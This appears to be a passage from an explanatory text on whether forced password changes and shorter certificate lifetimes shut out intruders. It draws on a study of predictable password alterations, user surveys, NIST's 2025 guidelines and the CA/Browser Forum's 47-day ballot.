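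The university gave the researchers 51,141 password hashes, the scrambled versions that a server stores instead of the passwords. Anyone with a copy of a hash can test guesses against it without contacting the server. Zhang and colleagues recovered 31,075 of the passwords this way. They then acted as an intruder who knows one password for an account and wants a later one.

The researchers assumed that many users alter the old password slightly instead of inventing a new one, for example by changing "tar!heel1" to "tar!heel2", or "$steve27" to "27$steve". They listed 534 small alterations of this kind and tried up to three in a row. The order of attempts matters because there are more than 150 million possible sequences of three. They used four-fifths of the accounts to work out which alterations to try first, and tested that order on the remaining fifth.

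In an offline attack, where the intruder can test as many guesses as he likes, the researchers recovered the later password in 41 per cent of accounts. Each success took less than three seconds on average. Such an attack is possible if, for example, the intruder has a file that the user encrypted with the later password.

An intruder who wants to get back into an email account usually has to guess online, and many servers lock an account after a few wrong attempts. For this case, Zhang and colleagues used only the 50 most successful alterations, one at a time. These recovered 17 per cent of the later passwords, with 4.2 guesses on average when they worked. Some successes took more than five guesses, so the intruder would get into 13 per cent of accounts with a limit of five guesses and 18 per cent with a limit of ten.

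The table treats each of these results as the share p of resets that fail.

| Intruder's position | p | Mean window, random resets every 90 days on average | Mean window, fixed resets every 90 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cannot guess the new password | 0 | 90 days | 45 days |
| Five online guesses | 0.13 | 103 days | 58 days |
| Ten online guesses | 0.18 | 110 days | 65 days |
| Offline attack | 0.41 | 153 days | 108 days |

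The online rows apply to a thief who reads someone's mail. They suggest that a forced change still removes him most of the time, and that when it fails, he stays only a few weeks longer. Zhang and colleagues conclude that it may be appropriate to abolish password expiry, but their online results alone do not show that expiry is useless against such a thief. Their case is stronger where an offline attack is possible, or where the inconvenience to users is large compared with what the account protects.

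### How far to trust the 41 per cent

The 41 per cent figure is based on 7,752 of the 10,374 accounts. The researchers had to leave out the others because for each of them they had cracked either no passwords or only the last one. If every excluded account would have resisted the attack, the share for the whole university would be 31 per cent, and the mean window with random resets would be about 130 days instead of 153.

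However, users with strong passwords did not always choose unpredictable replacements. Zhang and colleagues sorted the accounts into five equal groups by estimated password strength. They recovered 54 per cent of the later passwords in the weakest group and 22 per cent in the second weakest, but between 40 and 44 per cent in the three strongest. The researchers suggest that someone who has worked hard to invent a good password may not want to do it again three months later. If so, stricter rules about strength would make forced changes less effective.

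The 41 per cent is also probably lower than p, the chance that a single change fails. The researchers chose the later password at random from all those that followed the known one, so several changes might separate the two. Passwords only one change apart are probably more alike. The researchers' list of alterations was also incomplete, and a real intruder might know the user's habits.

Failures are also concentrated in certain accounts, because some users repeatedly alter their old passwords. In 4,532 of the accounts, the researchers had already found one password that was an alteration of an earlier one. In these accounts, the offline attack recovered a later password 63 per cent of the time. The overall figure of 41 per cent implies a rate of roughly 10 per cent for the other accounts, although the two analyses selected their passwords slightly differently.

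With random resets every 90 days on average, an intruder would last a mean of 243 days in the first group of accounts and 100 days in the second. Across all accounts, the mean would be about 184 days, and 14 per cent of intruders would still have access after a year. If every account had the same p, those figures would be 153 days and 9 per cent. More than nine in ten of the intruders who remained after a year would be in the accounts of habitual alterers. An intruder who gets past one change therefore has good reason to expect to get past the next, just as the thief who did not know the hazard rate became more patient the longer he survived.

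### Guessing a password that nobody has stolen

Regular changes give surprisingly little protection against an attacker who has never had the password and tries to guess it from nothing. People often say that they help here too, because the password may change while the attacker is still guessing.

Suppose there are N equally likely passwords and the attacker tries them one by one against whichever password is current. If the user never changes it, one full search is certain to succeed. If the user picks a new password at random halfway through, the attacker has a one-in-two chance of finding the old password in the first half of his search. If he misses it, he has a one-in-two chance that the new one lies in the half he has yet to try. His overall chance of success is therefore

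1 − ½ × ½ = 0.75

If the attacker has covered a share x of the list when the password changes, the user escapes with probability x(1 − x), so the change helps the user most when x is one half.

With n passwords in force for equal parts of the search, the attacker's chance of success is

1 − (1 − 1/n)ⁿ

This probability is 0.68 for four passwords, and it approaches 1 − 1/e, or about 0.63, as n grows. Even a user who changed the password after every guess would face a 63 per cent chance of having it guessed during one full search. If the attacker kept going until he succeeded, the changes would only double his average number of guesses, from about N/2 to N.

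The benefit is even smaller if the search is slow. Suppose a full search would take ten years. In the first year, the attacker has a 10 per cent chance of success if the password stays the same, and a 9.6 per cent chance if the user changes it every three months.

People choose some passwords more often than others, which can make forced changes harmful. Suppose that one user in ten has a password from the attacker's first batch of guesses, and one in twenty has a password from his second. If nobody changes their password between batches, he gets into 15 per cent of the accounts. If everyone chooses again with the same habits, he can use the first batch twice, which gets him into 19 per cent. Users who had avoided the most popular passwords may pick one of them the second time.

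These calculations assume that the attacker can always test the current password. If he copied the hashes only once, he can test guesses only against the passwords in use that day. If a password changes before he cracks it, his work is worthless unless the new password resembles the old one. *User Behaviors and Attitudes Under Password Expiration Policies* (Habib, Emami-Naeini and colleagues, 2018) says that cracking a password took several months when organisations first adopted expiry rules, so a monthly change may have seemed a reasonable defence. It cites a 2015 analysis by Chiasson and van Oorschot as showing that users can no longer change their passwords faster than attackers can potentially crack them.

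If cracking takes 60 days and resets come every 90 days on average, then about half the time the password is still in use when the attacker finds it. If cracking takes one day, it is still in use 99 per cent of the time. A server can slow the attacker by storing passwords in a form that makes each guess take more computation to test, which protects users without requiring them to do anything.

### How users respond

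The university data show what users chose, but not what they would have chosen without forced changes. Critics of expiry fear that users will pick simpler passwords, reuse ones from other accounts or keep forgetting the latest one. Habib and colleagues tested these fears with two surveys of workers recruited through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website where people are paid for small tasks. They analysed 356 responses to the survey about behaviour at work and 339 to the one about attitudes.

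In the first survey, 67 per cent said that their last password change was an alteration of the previous password. The most common alteration was capitalising a letter, which 30 per cent had done. About 24 per cent had created an entirely new password, and 10 per cent had reused one from another account. Two-thirds thought the new password was about as strong as the old one, and a quarter thought it was stronger. Still, 82 per cent agreed that frequent expiry makes a break-in less likely.

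The share of people who altered their old password is higher than the share of passwords that Zhang and colleagues recovered. This is to be expected, because an intruder may know that someone has changed a few characters and still not guess which ones.

Habib and colleagues found that people who had to change their passwords more often did not report updating them differently, and were no more likely to reuse passwords or lock themselves out. If people became lazier as changes became more frequent, p would rise along with λ, and extra resets would raise the effective hazard rate, (1 − p)λ, by less than the firm expected. The survey gives no sign of this, but it compares people with different employers and relies on what they remember and are willing to admit. Some of the password changes were also voluntary.

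Some people change their passwords voluntarily, so abolishing a rule does not reduce the reset rate to zero. In the second survey, 64 per cent of those whose employers had no expiry rule said they changed their work password periodically anyway. Almost half of those with a rule said they would keep changing theirs without it. A firm that abolishes forced changes may therefore lose less protection than the formula for λ suggests, although some of those who said they would continue may not do so.

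Forced changes also take time. Habib and colleagues describe an earlier survey of 4,573 employees of the US Department of Commerce, who had nine work passwords on average. Employees spent an estimated 12.4 hours a year changing passwords under a 90-day rule and 18.6 hours under a 60-day rule, or about 20 minutes per change. If an hour of work costs the employer 50 dollars, each change costs about 17 dollars, the same as the help-desk figure used in the earlier contest over an email account.

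A firm could reduce p by rejecting new passwords that resemble old ones. Zhang and colleagues advise against this because users would struggle to understand why the system rejected a password. Habib and colleagues instead recommend password managers that generate random passwords. An old random password wouldn't help an intruder guess the next one, so almost every change would shut him out. In Habib and colleagues' first survey, only 6.5 per cent of people had used a generator for their latest change.

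### The American rule

The US standards institute, NIST, now forbids mandatory periodic password changes in its rules for government systems. The July 2025 edition of *Digital Identity Guidelines* (Temoshok, Fenton and colleagues, 2025) states that organisations "SHALL NOT require subscribers to change passwords periodically". They must still force a change if there is evidence that someone has compromised the password. The 2017 edition said only that organisations "should not" require periodic changes. The guidelines are voluntary for private firms.

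NIST explained the earlier wording by arguing that people choose weaker passwords when they know they will soon have to replace them, and then make predictable changes such as increasing a number. There is good evidence for the predictable changes but less for the weaker passwords. Habib and colleagues found no sign of weaker passwords in what people reported, and Zhang and colleagues could not test the claim because they had no comparable accounts without password expiry.

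NIST's rule replaces blind resets with resets that depend on detecting an intruder. This does little harm where intruders soon give themselves away, but it helps an intruder who quietly reads what is in an account. If his victim would notice him after 180 days on average, and random resets averaging one every 90 days would fail to remove him 13 per cent of the time, abolishing those resets raises his mean window of access from 66 days to 180. If nobody ever notices him, there is no longer a scheduled change to remove him. An organisation that follows the rule therefore depends more on its ability to detect intruders.

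A password change after a theft can fail for the same reason as a scheduled one. The intruder knows the old password, so the results from North Carolina apply directly. Temoshok and colleagues require organisations to check each new password against a list of common or compromised ones, but the check compares whole passwords. If thieves have "dance#7" and the user switches to "dance#8", the check will not block the new password unless it is also on the list. Keeping the intruder out then depends on the limit on failed log-ins, which the guidelines also require.

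Temoshok and colleagues also try to make passwords harder to guess. A password must have at least 15 characters if it is the only thing a user needs to log in, but organisations must not require a mixture of letters, digits and symbols. They must also store passwords in a form that makes offline guessing take a lot of computation. These measures deal with attackers who have never had the password, whom periodic changes did little to stop.

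### Credentials that machines renew

NIST has abandoned scheduled changes for passwords, but the organisations that run web security are making them more frequent for certificates. A certificate links a website's name to a cryptographic key for a limited time, so that a browser can check it has reached the right site. Someone who steals the secret half of the key and can redirect the site's visitors can impersonate the site until the certificate expires.

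*Ballot SC081v3* (2025), from the CA/Browser Forum, a voluntary group of certificate issuers and browser makers, cuts the maximum life of a certificate in stages from 398 days to 47. Twenty-five issuers voted for it, as did Apple, Google, Microsoft and Mozilla, and five issuers abstained. The ballot took effect on 16 May 2025 (Zacharopoulos, *Results of Review Period*, 2025). *SC081v3 and the 47‑Day Certificate Era* (2025) gives the dates in the table, and Encryption Consulting confirms that the first reduction is in force. The last column applies when a site uses each certificate for its full life and a thief steals the key at a random moment.

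| Certificates issued | Longest life | Thief's mean window |
|---|---|---|
| Before 15 March 2026 | 398 days | 199 days |
| From 15 March 2026 | 200 days | 100 days |
| From 15 March 2027 | 100 days | 50 days |
| From 15 March 2029 | 47 days | 23.5 days |

The Forum wants shorter certificate lives mainly because certificates can be wrong or out of date. A web address may change owners while the previous owner still holds a valid certificate for it, and issuers sometimes make mistakes. Shorter lives also make it easier to replace a type of cryptography found to be flawed. The Forum expects them to lead more sites to automate renewals, but describes this as a side benefit.

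A certificate issuer that learns of a stolen key can revoke the certificate early, but browsers may still accept it because they do not reliably find out. Checking every certificate online slows down web pages, and the answer may be missing or out of date. Browsers do enforce expiry dates very reliably. A stolen password is easier to revoke, because the firm's own server checks every password and can reject a stolen one as soon as the firm learns of the theft. Schneier made the same point about credit cards, whose expiry dates matter less now that shops check the cards against a database. However, a firm often doesn't know that someone has stolen a password.

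A machine can also generate a random key unrelated to the last one. If the site does this at each renewal, the old key is useless once its certificate expires, and p is practically zero. But if the site keeps the same key, the thief can use it with the new certificate, which is public. Renewal then doesn't work as a reset, however short the certificate's life.

Automation reduces the work of renewing certificates but does not eliminate it. When Wilson (2025) put the proposal to the Forum in *Discussion Period Begins*, the certificate issuer HARICA supported reducing certificate lifetimes to 100 days but opposed 47. It expected to issue eight times as many certificates within three years and feared that this would strain the public logs that record them. It also argued that a well-placed attacker could exploit even a five-day certificate, and that the new owner of a web address can ask the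 issuer to revoke the old certificate.

The table gives some support to HARICA's preference for 100 days. Each step roughly doubles the number of renewals, but the first shortens the thief's mean window by 99 days, the second by 50 and the last by only about 26. HARICA still voted for the final version of the ballot.
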